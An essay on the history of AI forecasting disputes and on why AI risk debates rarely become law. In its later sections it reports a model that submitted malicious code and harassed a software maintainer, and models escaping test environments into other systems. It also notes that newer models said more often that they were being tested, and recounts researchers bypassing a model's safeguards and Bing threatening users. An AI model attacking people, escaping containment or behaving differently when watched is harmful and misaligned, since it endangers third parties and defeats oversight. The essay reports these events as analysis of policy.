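AI researchers had made large promises before. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked such forecasts in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, and in the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that researchers were mistaking a first success for the start of steady progress. He wrote that, by their standard, the first man to climb a tree could have claimed progress toward the moon. He expected them to get stuck because their programs followed explicit rules, whereas people use skills they can't fully put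 into words to see what matters in a situation. A cook, for example, notices that the sauce is about to burn without checking a list of signs.

Dreyfus had also observed that chess programs in 1965 could not yet play even at an amateur level. When one beat him in 1967, AI researchers celebrated as if he had predicted that no program ever would.

In Britain the dispute affected funding. The Science Research Council, which paid for most university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field. McCarthy notes in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill was famous for his work on fluids and said he had no previous acquaintance with AI. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and comments by four other scientists. Lighthill accepted that industrial automation and computer models of the brain were worth studying,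 but he was scathing about the work meant to connect them, especially general-purpose robots.

Lighthill's main technical reason was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has 30 possible moves at each step, it must consider 900 sequences for two steps, 810,000 for four and 729 million for six. Methods that worked on a small puzzle would therefore fail on a real problem. John McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name, replied that Lighthill's categories left out the field's main business, studying how problem-solving works whether a brain or a machine does it. Public funding for AI in Britain nevertheless ended at all but a few universities.

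Borup and Konrad describe how expectations can collapse suddenly after a period of growth and later rise again in the same field. AI has gone through this more than once. Lighthill was largely right about the programs of 1973, and Dreyfus about the trouble with hand-written rules. But today's language models learn from examples instead of following such rules, so we can't infer much about them from either man's criticism of the older methods. Simon and Newell correctly predicted that a computer would become the best chess player, but IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, until 1997, 29 years after their deadline.

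### How "if" becomes "then"

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) argued that talk about future technology often depends on a misleading use of if-then sentences. A writer opens with a possibility ("if we could stop aging") and moves to a consequence that needs attention now ("then we must decide who has a right to the treatment"). By the end of the sentence, the writer is treating the possibility as settled. In the most extreme version, writers accuse anyone who doubts that science will soon defeat aging of being an accomplice to millions of deaths. Nordmann objected that ethical attention is scarce, and that thinking about immortality takes time away from technologies already changing people's lives.

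A May 2023 statement about AI went through a similar change. Hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Someone could sign it while believing the risk was one percent, just as people wear seat belts without expecting to crash. Less than two weeks later, as Fisher and Severini recount, António Guterres, then the UN secretary-general, described the developers of AI as declaring it "an existential threat to humanity". He had turned a call for precautions against a possible danger into an announcement that the danger already existed.

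Extrapolating trends makes this slide easier. Nordmann cites draft minutes from a workshop on devices that let paralyzed people spell words through electrodes in the brain. Users had managed 2 bits of information a minute in 2002 and 40 about four years later, a doubling roughly every 11 months. According to the minutes, users might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020 at that rate. Nordmann replied that nobody had shown why the rate should continue, and that spelling by concentration isn't an early form of transmitting thoughts.

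Progress did not follow the predicted schedule, but it went further than Nordmann's tone suggested it would. In 2023 researchers at Stanford reported an implant that let a woman who had lost her speech communicate at 62 words a minute, somewhat under half the speed of ordinary conversation. The implant detected her attempts to move her mouth, so Nordmann's point about thoughts still holds.

Nordmann's clearest target in AI was Nick Bostrom, who had argued in 2006 that assuming AI was impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Bostrom concluded that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann complained that this reversed the burden of proof. Climate campaigners had to show that the planet was warming, whereas Bostrom asked doubters to show that intelligent machines were not coming. Nordmann wanted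 people to look at existing research programs instead.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in 2008. She argued that a ban on speculation would leave scientists without ethical guidance until it was too late to use it, and that the focus should be on which problems are most worth solving. An unlikely disaster can deserve more attention than a certain nuisance. Suppose a city can prevent either $1 million of certain damage or a 1 percent chance of $1 billion of damage. The second has an expected cost of $10 million, ten times as much. Her reply works if somebody can defend the 1 percent. With no basis for the figure, the city could justify almost any expense by imagining a large enough disaster, and Nordmann's complaint would apply again. Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, takes a position between them. He thinks speculation has a place as exploratory philosophy, provided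 that people examine what kind of knowledge it contains and don't present it as applied ethics.

Twenty years later, Bostrom's advice about AI looks better than Nordmann's. A reader who had studied only the AI programs running in 2006 would have been badly prepared for 2026. But that doesn't make Bostrom's form of argument reliable, because people also used it for a technology that never arrived.

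### The assembler that nobody built

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that would build things by placing each piece of matter exactly where it should go. They could make almost anything cheaply and repair the body cell by cell. They might also copy themselves. Drexler warned that runaway copiers could consume the living world, a scenario known as "grey goo".

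Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that assemblers could not work. To control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to hold many atoms at once, and its "fingers", also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because the atoms they carried would bond to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in living cells, have neither problem.

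The two men continued the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley asked what Drexler's machines would use in place of fingers. He argued that something like a ribosome would need water and could make only the kinds of material that living things make, which excludes steel and silicon. Drexler answered that assemblers would work without water, with mechanical devices guiding reactive molecules into place. Smalley thought this brought back the problem of the fingers, and he ended by accusing Drexler of frightening children.

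Neither could settle the matter by demonstrating a working machine, because none existed. Drexler had shown that molecular construction happens in nature, but Smalley had pointed out that nobody knew the chemistry needed to go further. Both also had something at stake besides the science. Drexler had built his reputation on the idea of molecular construction. Smalley had urged Congress to fund nanotechnology, and stories about grey goo threatened public support for it.

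They were arguing about a field whose name covered very different activities. Borup and Konrad call nanotechnology an umbrella term that grouped existing work in physics, chemistry and biology under one promising label. Most of the money went to that existing work, not to assemblers. The work helped produce better screens, new coatings and the fatty particles that carry the active ingredient of some Covid-19 vaccines. Forty years after Drexler's book, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, so neither the promised abundance nor the grey goo has come.

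A less dramatic fear, that tiny manufactured particles might be toxic, did turn out to be worth pursuing. Nordmann notes that by 2007 scientists were asking about this, which had started a serious discussion of how to regulate the particles. The blog post *Against nanoethics* applies his argument to assemblers, which had drawn attention away from such questions. Advocates of preparing for assemblers had said they might arrive within 20 to 50 years, and Bostrom said much the same of intelligent machines. In 2006 nobody could rule out either one. They differed in what researchers could build next, but that difference could not be seen by arguing only that both were possible.

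### Who feels surest?

*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) warns that confidence in a technology doesn't simply rise with closeness to it. MacKenzie had seen this in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his study of how engineers made nuclear missiles hit their targets. The engineers who built and tested the guidance systems knew how many things could go wrong. People who relied on the missiles but hadn't built them had fewer doubts. Outsiders committed to an alternative had the most. One was Barry Goldwater, who preferred bombers and made the missiles' accuracy an issue when he ran for president in 1964. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the line starts high, falls to a trough for the users and rises again for these outsiders.

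AI company leaders depend on research that other people do, yet they seem more certain about AI's future than most researchers. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts Mark Zuckerberg's statement that superintelligence is "in sight" with experts' more skeptical view. Barfield found in 2025 that many researchers attribute such claims to marketing.

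But leaders have also seen unreleased models, so real knowledge could explain their confidence too. One way to separate the explanations is to ask the engineers who build those models. If MacKenzie's pattern holds, they should be less sure than both their bosses and outsiders who only use the products. The evidence is mixed. Helen Toner told Congress in 2024, in testimony that Fisher and Severini quote, that policy circles often treated AGI as a pipe dream or a sales pitch while engineers at the big companies pursued it seriously. That suggests, contrary to MacKenzie's pattern, that people closer to the work are more confident. In the LEAP surveys, people from the AI industry and economists made much the same forecasts.

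The pattern has problems even where it was meant to apply. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed scientists who build computer models of the climate. She found that they were sometimes worse than the models' users at spotting flaws, and that makers and users were often hard to tell apart. In a comment under the blog post *Trusting the Models* (2006), she adds that people who work with theories can also lack steady skepticism toward them. The line between makers and users is even less clear in AI, since engineers use one model to write much of the code for the next.

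One person can also be in two places on the graph. Brown and Michael suggest that scientists are cautious as researchers and confident when they need investment, without feeling any contradiction. Altman, for example, was modest about adoption in his August 2026 interview and far bolder about the next models when speaking to a business audience. Brown and Michael point out that entrepreneurs can profit as soon as hopes rise, while investors, patients and governments suffer most of the harm if those hopes fail years later.

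### Mood, money and ideology

People in the AI debate often attribute their opponents' views to something other than evidence. Fisher and Severini collect three such explanations. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI researcher who left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament and described himself as "mildly depressed". Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI, divided the pessimists into naive ideologues and opportunists, such as chief executives who want regulation to keep out new competitors. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two critics of the industry, argued in 2024 that the optimism comes less from science than from a political ideology with roots in eugenics.

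Experiments support the idea that feelings affect judgments of risk. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues found that telling people a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits tended to make them think its risks smaller, even though they were told nothing about risks. The participants seem to have judged the risks by their general feeling about the technology. The LEAP experts were more hopeful than the public about AI's overall effect on the United States, but they also thought a major AI-caused disaster much more likely. If general feelings explained most of the disagreement about AI, the people who expect the most good from it should expect the least harm.

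Financial interest is easier to document. AI companies need investors, and a rule that only large companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from smaller competitors. But financial interests don't all favor the same view. Andreessen would gain from light regulation, so his own test counts against him as well. Hinton gave up a job before he began warning the public. LEAP's industry employees made forecasts that differed little from those of its economists, which suggests that money doesn't strongly shape forecasts. However, few of the panelists came from the leading laboratories, where employees have the most to gain.

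Gebru and Torres rely mainly on history, tracing how ideas passed from one group of thinkers to another. The connections they trace are real, and Fisher and Severini follow a similar line from believers in a technological "singularity", such as Kurzweil, to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which influenced many people who now work on AI risk. Belsunces Gonçalves also sees an ideology that combines hostility to regulation with concern for the far future. This account has a serious weakness as an explanation of the disagreement, because people who share this intellectual background are on opposite sides. Andreessen wants to build faster, while the "naive ideologues" he mocks want to slow down. There is also some evidence that the background doesn't have a large effect on forecasts. People with ties to effective altruism were heavily overrepresented in LEAP, but correcting for this barely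 changed the results.

Even if all three explanations were true, they would not show that anybody's argument was wrong. Lighthill's report, for example, mentions a theory, which he called highly uncertain, that men do creative work to make up for being unable to give birth. He remarked that building robots would then be the ideal compensation. If roboticists did have this motive, it would still have no bearing on the combinatorial explosion.

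Motives matter when people have to take someone's word. Imagine an executive who would announce rapid progress 90 percent of the time if it were happening and 90 percent of the time if it weren't. The announcement is no evidence either way, so Ann should believe in rapid progress exactly as much as she did before, not less. If the executive also publishes a proof that anyone can check, the motive stops mattering. Motives matter a great deal for the data that Anthropic redacted from METR's report, because outsiders can't examine it.

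### Too early to know, too late to change

Projections are unreliable, but waiting for facts can also cause problems, as David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people could change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many other things depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Lawmakers now face a version of this problem, known as the evidence dilemma, with AI.

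Suppose Ann's law firm stops hiring juniors in 2027 because AI drafts its contracts. The firm could easily reverse the decision the next year. In 2040 it may discover that nobody under forty knows how to catch the AI's mistakes. Reversing the decision would then be harder, because the firm would have no one to train new lawyers and its clients would be used to lower prices. Ben could have predicted this in 2027, but only as one projection among many, and Ann could have replied that the AI of 2040 would not make such mistakes.

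Collingridge recommended choices that people can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong, rather than better forecasting, which he did not think would solve the problem. Ann's firm could keep hiring a few juniors as insurance. This also costs money, and the firm will spend it only if it takes Ben's fear seriously before there is proof. AI also differs from older technologies in how easily its makers can change it. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers in an afternoon, whereas nobody could remove a motorway that quickly, but it can't recall a model once others have downloaded it.

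### What people could observe by 2026

Drexler and Smalley argued about a machine that did not exist. People who argue about AI in 2026 can test working systems, so some old hopes and fears are no longer speculation.

Simon and Newell promised that a computer would prove an important theorem by 1968. Computers have since helped with important proofs, but usually by checking cases within a strategy that people had devised. More recently, as *AI Is Not Normal Technology* mentions, OpenAI used a model to disprove a central conjecture in discrete geometry, so nobody can reasonably call it a fantasy that machines might contribute to important mathematics.

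People had also long feared that an AI might deceive or attack outsiders to finish a task, and this has now happened. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, described a case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). During a test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute had left internet access on and turned the model's cyber safeguards off, and it found that no harm resulted. It then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person unconnected with the test. The model attacked just as often, although when the institute asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

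The incident shows that a leading model can behave this way, but not what later models will do. The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. Ann can take this as a sign that training is fixing the problem, while Ben can suspect that the models behave better when they think someone is watching. Researchers can investigate which of them is right, for instance by making tests harder to recognize, whereas Drexler and Smalley never had such a way to resolve their disagreement.

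Other expectations remain projections. In a 2024 essay, Amodei imagined people living twice as long, but nobody could observe a doubled lifespan directly until well into the next century. Researchers might see signs of slower aging sooner, but they would still have to extrapolate from them. Yampolskiy's fear that people will permanently lose control of a superintelligence is even harder to check. If it hasn't happened yet, it could still happen later, and if it did happen, there might be no survivors to confirm it.

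## Why does the debate so seldom become policy?

Lawmakers have to decide what to do about fears like Yampolskiy's before anyone can check them. People on several sides complain that lawmakers have decided almost nothing. That is largely true of the United States Congress, which has done little to rein in the industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It is less true of American states, which enacted 131 of 1,134 AI bills in 2025, by an industry group's count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But that count covers AI bills of every kind, and a law against fake videos, for example, doesn't depend on a forecast of superintelligence.

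### Eight proposals

The table lists eight proposals that do depend on a view of how dangerous AI is or will become.

| Proposal | What it takes for granted | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter asking for a six-month pause, March 2023 | AI more powerful than GPT-4 could soon be too risky to build without new safeguards | No leading company paused, and no government made them |
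| Statement on extinction risk, May 2023 | AI has a real chance of causing human extinction | Hundreds of experts and leaders signed, but it asks for no particular measure |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | The largest models could soon help someone cause mass deaths or $500 million in damage | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it |
| EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, 2024 | The most capable models may cause harm on a large scale | Duties began in August 2025, with enforcement due to start a year later |
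| California's SB 53, 2025 | A catastrophe is possible, and company reports could help officials see it coming | In effect since January 2026 |
| Statement against superintelligence, October 2025 | Companies could build superintelligence before anyone can control it | No government has adopted the ban |
| US directive on two Anthropic models, June 2026 | An existing model was already dangerous in the wrong hands | In force for 18 days |
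| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Superintelligence is near and dangerous enough to ban now | Congress has not passed it |

The two California bills make the most useful comparison. The same state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote both, and the same governor decided on them a year apart. Both applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and forbidden them to release one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 mostly requires the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns.

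Experts still disagreed about AI when SB 53 was signed, a year after SB 1047 was vetoed, so agreement can't explain why SB 53 succeeded. SB 53 was less demanding and met less resistance from the industry. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic endorsed SB 53. The comparison can't show which difference mattered more, because companies naturally fight a mild law less hard. Like SB 53, the European duties rely heavily on documents, tests and incident reports.

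The June 2026 directive was much harsher, yet it took effect within hours because nobody had to vote on it. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was open to the public. Researchers at Amazon then got around those safeguards and had Fable 5 identify flaws in software. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

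In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company later tested other models, including much weaker ones, and wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that these models could find the same flaws. Anthropic had a great deal to lose, so the government's case may have been stronger than the company's account suggests. The controls ended on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also promised to give government testers early access to future models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

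The government had acted three days after the release, without any expert consensus that the model was dangerous. Both sides agreed that governments should have the power to block unsafe releases. Anthropic repeated this in its statement of protest, but said the government should use that power through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. No such process existed, and Anthropic pointed out that governments also have no agreed standard for how bad a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) must be before they should act.

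So in the measures that took effect, governments either mainly asked companies for information or used a power that officials already had. The proposals to stop companies from building something needed a new law or voluntary restraint by the companies, and neither happened.

### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence dilemma. AI's abilities grow quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work or that do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime.

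Policy is delayed partly because AI is hard to test. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about the same on standard tests. Companies also know things about their training data and internal tests that they don't tell regulators, sometimes for legitimate commercial reasons.

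The limit of 10²⁶ calculations shows the danger of acting early. It applies to the computing power used to train a model. Since lawmakers first chose such limits, developers have learned to get better results by letting a model compute for longer while it answers. A company could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ calculations, just under the limit, and let it work on each question ten times as long as its competitors' models do. That model might outperform one that the law covers and still be exempt.

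AI can advance considerably while policymakers wait. The report came out in February 2026, using research published before December 2025, and said that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May, METR put the figure for Mythos Preview at about three hours. Major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

The report makes no policy recommendations. That may be one reason its writing group could include Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper, who have taken different positions on what governments should do when they lack evidence.

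### How much evidence is enough?

In 2024 Bommasani and 16 co-authors, including Narayanan, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argued that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting "highly committal" policies. They wanted researchers to list the risks, measure how much AI adds to each, list the possible policies, and work out which policies would suit which circumstances. Measuring what AI adds matters because a model that explains how to make a poison adds little danger if the same instructions are in any library.

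Politicians made similar arguments against SB 1047. Representative Zoe Lofgren and several colleagues wrote to Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. In his veto message, Newsom wrote that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote both and reply that such demands can keep the evidence from ever appearing. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Past success can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those flights had made engineers more willing to neglect warnings. Casper and colleagues add that industries have often called for more research to delay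 regulation, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies did.

They also found that five of the 2024 proposal's 17 authors had company ties that the article didn't disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. Readers should have known this, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. The comparison with tobacco has limits. By the mid-1960s researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, and the industry was denying it. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause extinction, so a request for more evidence isn't necessarily a trick.

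The best part of the reply by Casper and colleagues is its distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and process rules, which govern how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence.

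Suppose a strict safety rule costs $2 billion and would prevent $40 billion of damage if a suspected danger is real. The rule is worth having if the chance that the danger is real is above 5 percent (2 ÷ 40). Ann puts the chance at 20 percent and Ben at 1 percent, so Ann wants the rule and Ben doesn't. Suppose also that a reporting rule costs $20 million and would reveal in time whether the danger is real, so that the government could impose the strict rule only if necessary. If the danger is real, the reporting rule saves $38 billion, the damage minus the cost of the strict rule.

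| Expected net benefit | Ann (20%) | Ben (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule now | $6 billion | −$1.6 billion |
| Reports that always give enough warning | $7.58 billion | $0.36 billion |
| Reports that give enough warning half the time | $3.78 billion | $0.17 billion |

Ann and Ben both prefer the reporting rule if the reports always give enough warning. If the reports do so only half the time, Ben still prefers that rule, but Ann wants the strict rule now. Casper and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest when danger develops slowly enough for officials to read about it and respond. People who expect AI to speed up its own development expect much less warning, so they have reason to consider reports inadequate.

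The two groups of researchers are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and his co-authors want strong evidence for policies that commit governments to a lot, and Casper and colleagues mainly defend rules that commit them to very little. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, which they published in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). When Newsom signed SB 53 that September, his office said that the law built on the report's recommendations. None of this settles how much evidence would justify a pause or a ban, the question that divides people who expect superintelligence soon from people who don't.

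### Can a probability of extinction justify a law?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on experts' estimates of how likely a danger is, even when direct evidence of it can't exist yet. Their objection is partly about legitimacy. They say a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and a liberal democracy should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

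A forecaster with neither past cases nor a theory to point to could still cite a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that success on ordinary questions is almost no evidence of skill at forecasting very unlikely events. Suppose 1,000 possible disasters each have a 0.01 percent chance of happening, and none happens. Fay gives each the correct probability, while Gus says 1 percent, a hundred times too high. Under the Brier score, Gus's total penalty for these forecasts is only 0.1 (1,000 × 0.01²). They also forecast two elections, and Fay gives each winner 60 percent while Gus gives 70 percent. Fay's penalty there is 0.32 (2 × 0.4²) and Gus's is 0.18 (2 × 0.3²), so Gus finishes ahead overall.

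In a more general version of this example, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that reliably showing that someone like Fay is better than someone like Gus would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. They add that the logarithmic score infinitely penalizes anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a number at the high end.

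Readers of the essay raised two good objections. One pointed out that uncertainty about the risk also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they know. Another noted that a policymaker needs to know how much a law would change the risk, which a single probability doesn't show. If Ann thinks the risk is 10 percent, she should support a costly pause that would lower it to 5 percent, but perhaps not one that would lower it only to 9.9 percent.

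Narayanan and Kapoor would answer the first objection by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a value judgment, and governments don't always make it. A drug company has to show that its product is safe and effective before selling it, even though this limits its freedom and that of patients. Someone who thinks AI companies are imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it could likewise put the burden of proof on the companies.

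*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends using probabilities even for unique events. Hickman, who works for Metaculus, argues that they can inform policy and let the public see who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree when the forecasts concern AI's abilities and economic effects, but they object to forecasts of extinction, for which no track record can exist.

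Relying only on past data would not be neutral either. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from the number of people AI has killed so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction. But that estimate would describe today's AI, and people are worried about future AI.

The three measures in the table that took effect could be justified without estimating the probability of extinction. A law requiring incident reports makes sense whether the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent or 0.1 percent. The dispute about probabilities matters much more for a pause or a ban, which is hard to justify unless the danger is considerable.

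### Unclear terms and opposite remedies

The failed proposals also used terms that would be hard to apply. The October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. It gave no way to measure either. Since weeks of structured debate hardly changed the views of 22 well-informed people, requiring broad consensus might make the ban permanent.

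*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, has a more immediate problem with its definition of superintelligence. According to its official summary, the ban covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is closer to most definitions of AGI than to superintelligence, and some researchers believe AGI already exists. A prosecutor might therefore be able to argue that a model already on sale is illegal, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

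Still, unclear terms probably didn't determine whether these proposals became law. Newsom objected in his veto message that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then signed SB 53, which has a similar limit. The EU adopted a limit of 10²⁵ calculations despite the same weakness. Lawmakers who want a law can accept an imperfect measure and revise it later.

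Compromise is harder when people want opposite things. In the summer of 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of test environments and into other organizations' systems, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders cited these incidents as a reason to halt advanced development. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that a bipartisan group of ten House members cited such incidents when they asked their leaders to speed up existing oversight bills. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting development would make the world less safe. None of them disputes that the models escaped, so better evidence about the incidents would not reconcile their positions.

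### Lobbying, China and jurisdiction

Disagreement among experts is not enough by itself to prevent legislation. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues checked seven jurisdictions for 15 kinds of process rule, such as incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The EU had adopted nine fully and five partly, while the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI safety. Both had access to the same research, so something other than the state of the science must account for most of the difference.

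Utah's experience suggests what it might be. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill much like SB 53, and a House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the Republican White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill died in the senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts, although the legislators had learned nothing new about AI.

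Much of the American argument is about whether the federal government or the states should make the rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge such laws in court. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the override. Two House members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. In November one of them, Lori Trahan, proposed changing it so that stricter state laws would survive.

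On 1 December Fiefia debated the question with Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, and Alan Butler, who heads a privacy organization. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that all three agreed AI needs more oversight. Schruers wanted a single national standard, because different rules in every state are expensive, especially for small businesses. Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Fiefia wanted the states to keep authority over matters such as children's safety and fraud. Their disagreement has little to do with when superintelligence will arrive. Schruers' point about small businesses applies poorly to the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models above the 10²⁶ limit.

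Industry pressure clearly matters, though it doesn't always succeed. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after Schruers' group had asked him to veto it. Colorado, however, weakened a 2024 law that was mainly about discrimination by systems already in use, for example in hiring. After Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued, the governor signed the weaker replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Butler's organization says the new law drops many important safety and testing requirements. The original law didn't rest on a forecast about superintelligence, so Colorado's case shows that rules about present harms can run into the same opposition as rules about future ones.

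Competition with China is another common reason for rejecting strict rules. If the United States slows down and China doesn't, the argument goes, Americans will lose their lead and the world will be no safer. Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union, and that the United States and China could do something similar now. The China argument works best against a pause and is much weaker against reporting rules, which take little time away from research. China also has binding AI rules of its own.

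People's views on China also depend on what they expect from AI. If AI spreads as electricity did, being a year behind in the laboratory does a country fairly little harm, and it can proceed carefully. If superintelligence is a few years away, a one-year lead might decide which country dominates, or which one first loses control of the AI it built. So people who cite China are often relying on a forecast, even when they present the issue as one of national interest.

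Judging by the record, strong measures fail in the United States mainly because of politics, but expert disagreement helps their opponents. A governor who wants to veto a bill, or a company that wants to stop it, can quote a respected scientist who thinks the danger is remote. If nearly all scientists agreed that the danger was close, a veto would at least be harder to defend.

### Worried voters

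Public concern about AI has grown without settling what the law should be. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an NBC exit poll at the November 2026 midterms, a majority described AI and data centers as a major influence on how they voted. The question combined two issues, and someone who votes against a data center because of its effect on the local water supply may have no opinion about superintelligence. In another 2026 poll, 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41 percent a year earlier.

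Suppose 60 out of 100 voters are very worried about AI, but 25 of them mainly want limits on data centers, 20 want protection for jobs, and 15 want a ban on superintelligence. No measure is then the first choice of more than a quarter of voters. A politician can win all 60 votes by promising to "do something about AI", but loses some of them after choosing a particular bill, especially if it would raise prices or close a local employer.

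The elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress, and many of them had promised to investigate AI companies. By December they were arguing over who would lead the investigations. Hakeem Jeffries, expected to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority.

Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Even if Democrats united behind a single bill, they would need Republican votes to make it law.

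## Can people agree on policy without agreeing about the future?

Legislators who need their opponents' votes usually look for a measure that both sides want, even if for different reasons, rather than trying to win the underlying argument first. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the result an incompletely theorized agreement. People agree on what to do, and perhaps on a modest reason for it, but not on the deeper theory that would justify it.

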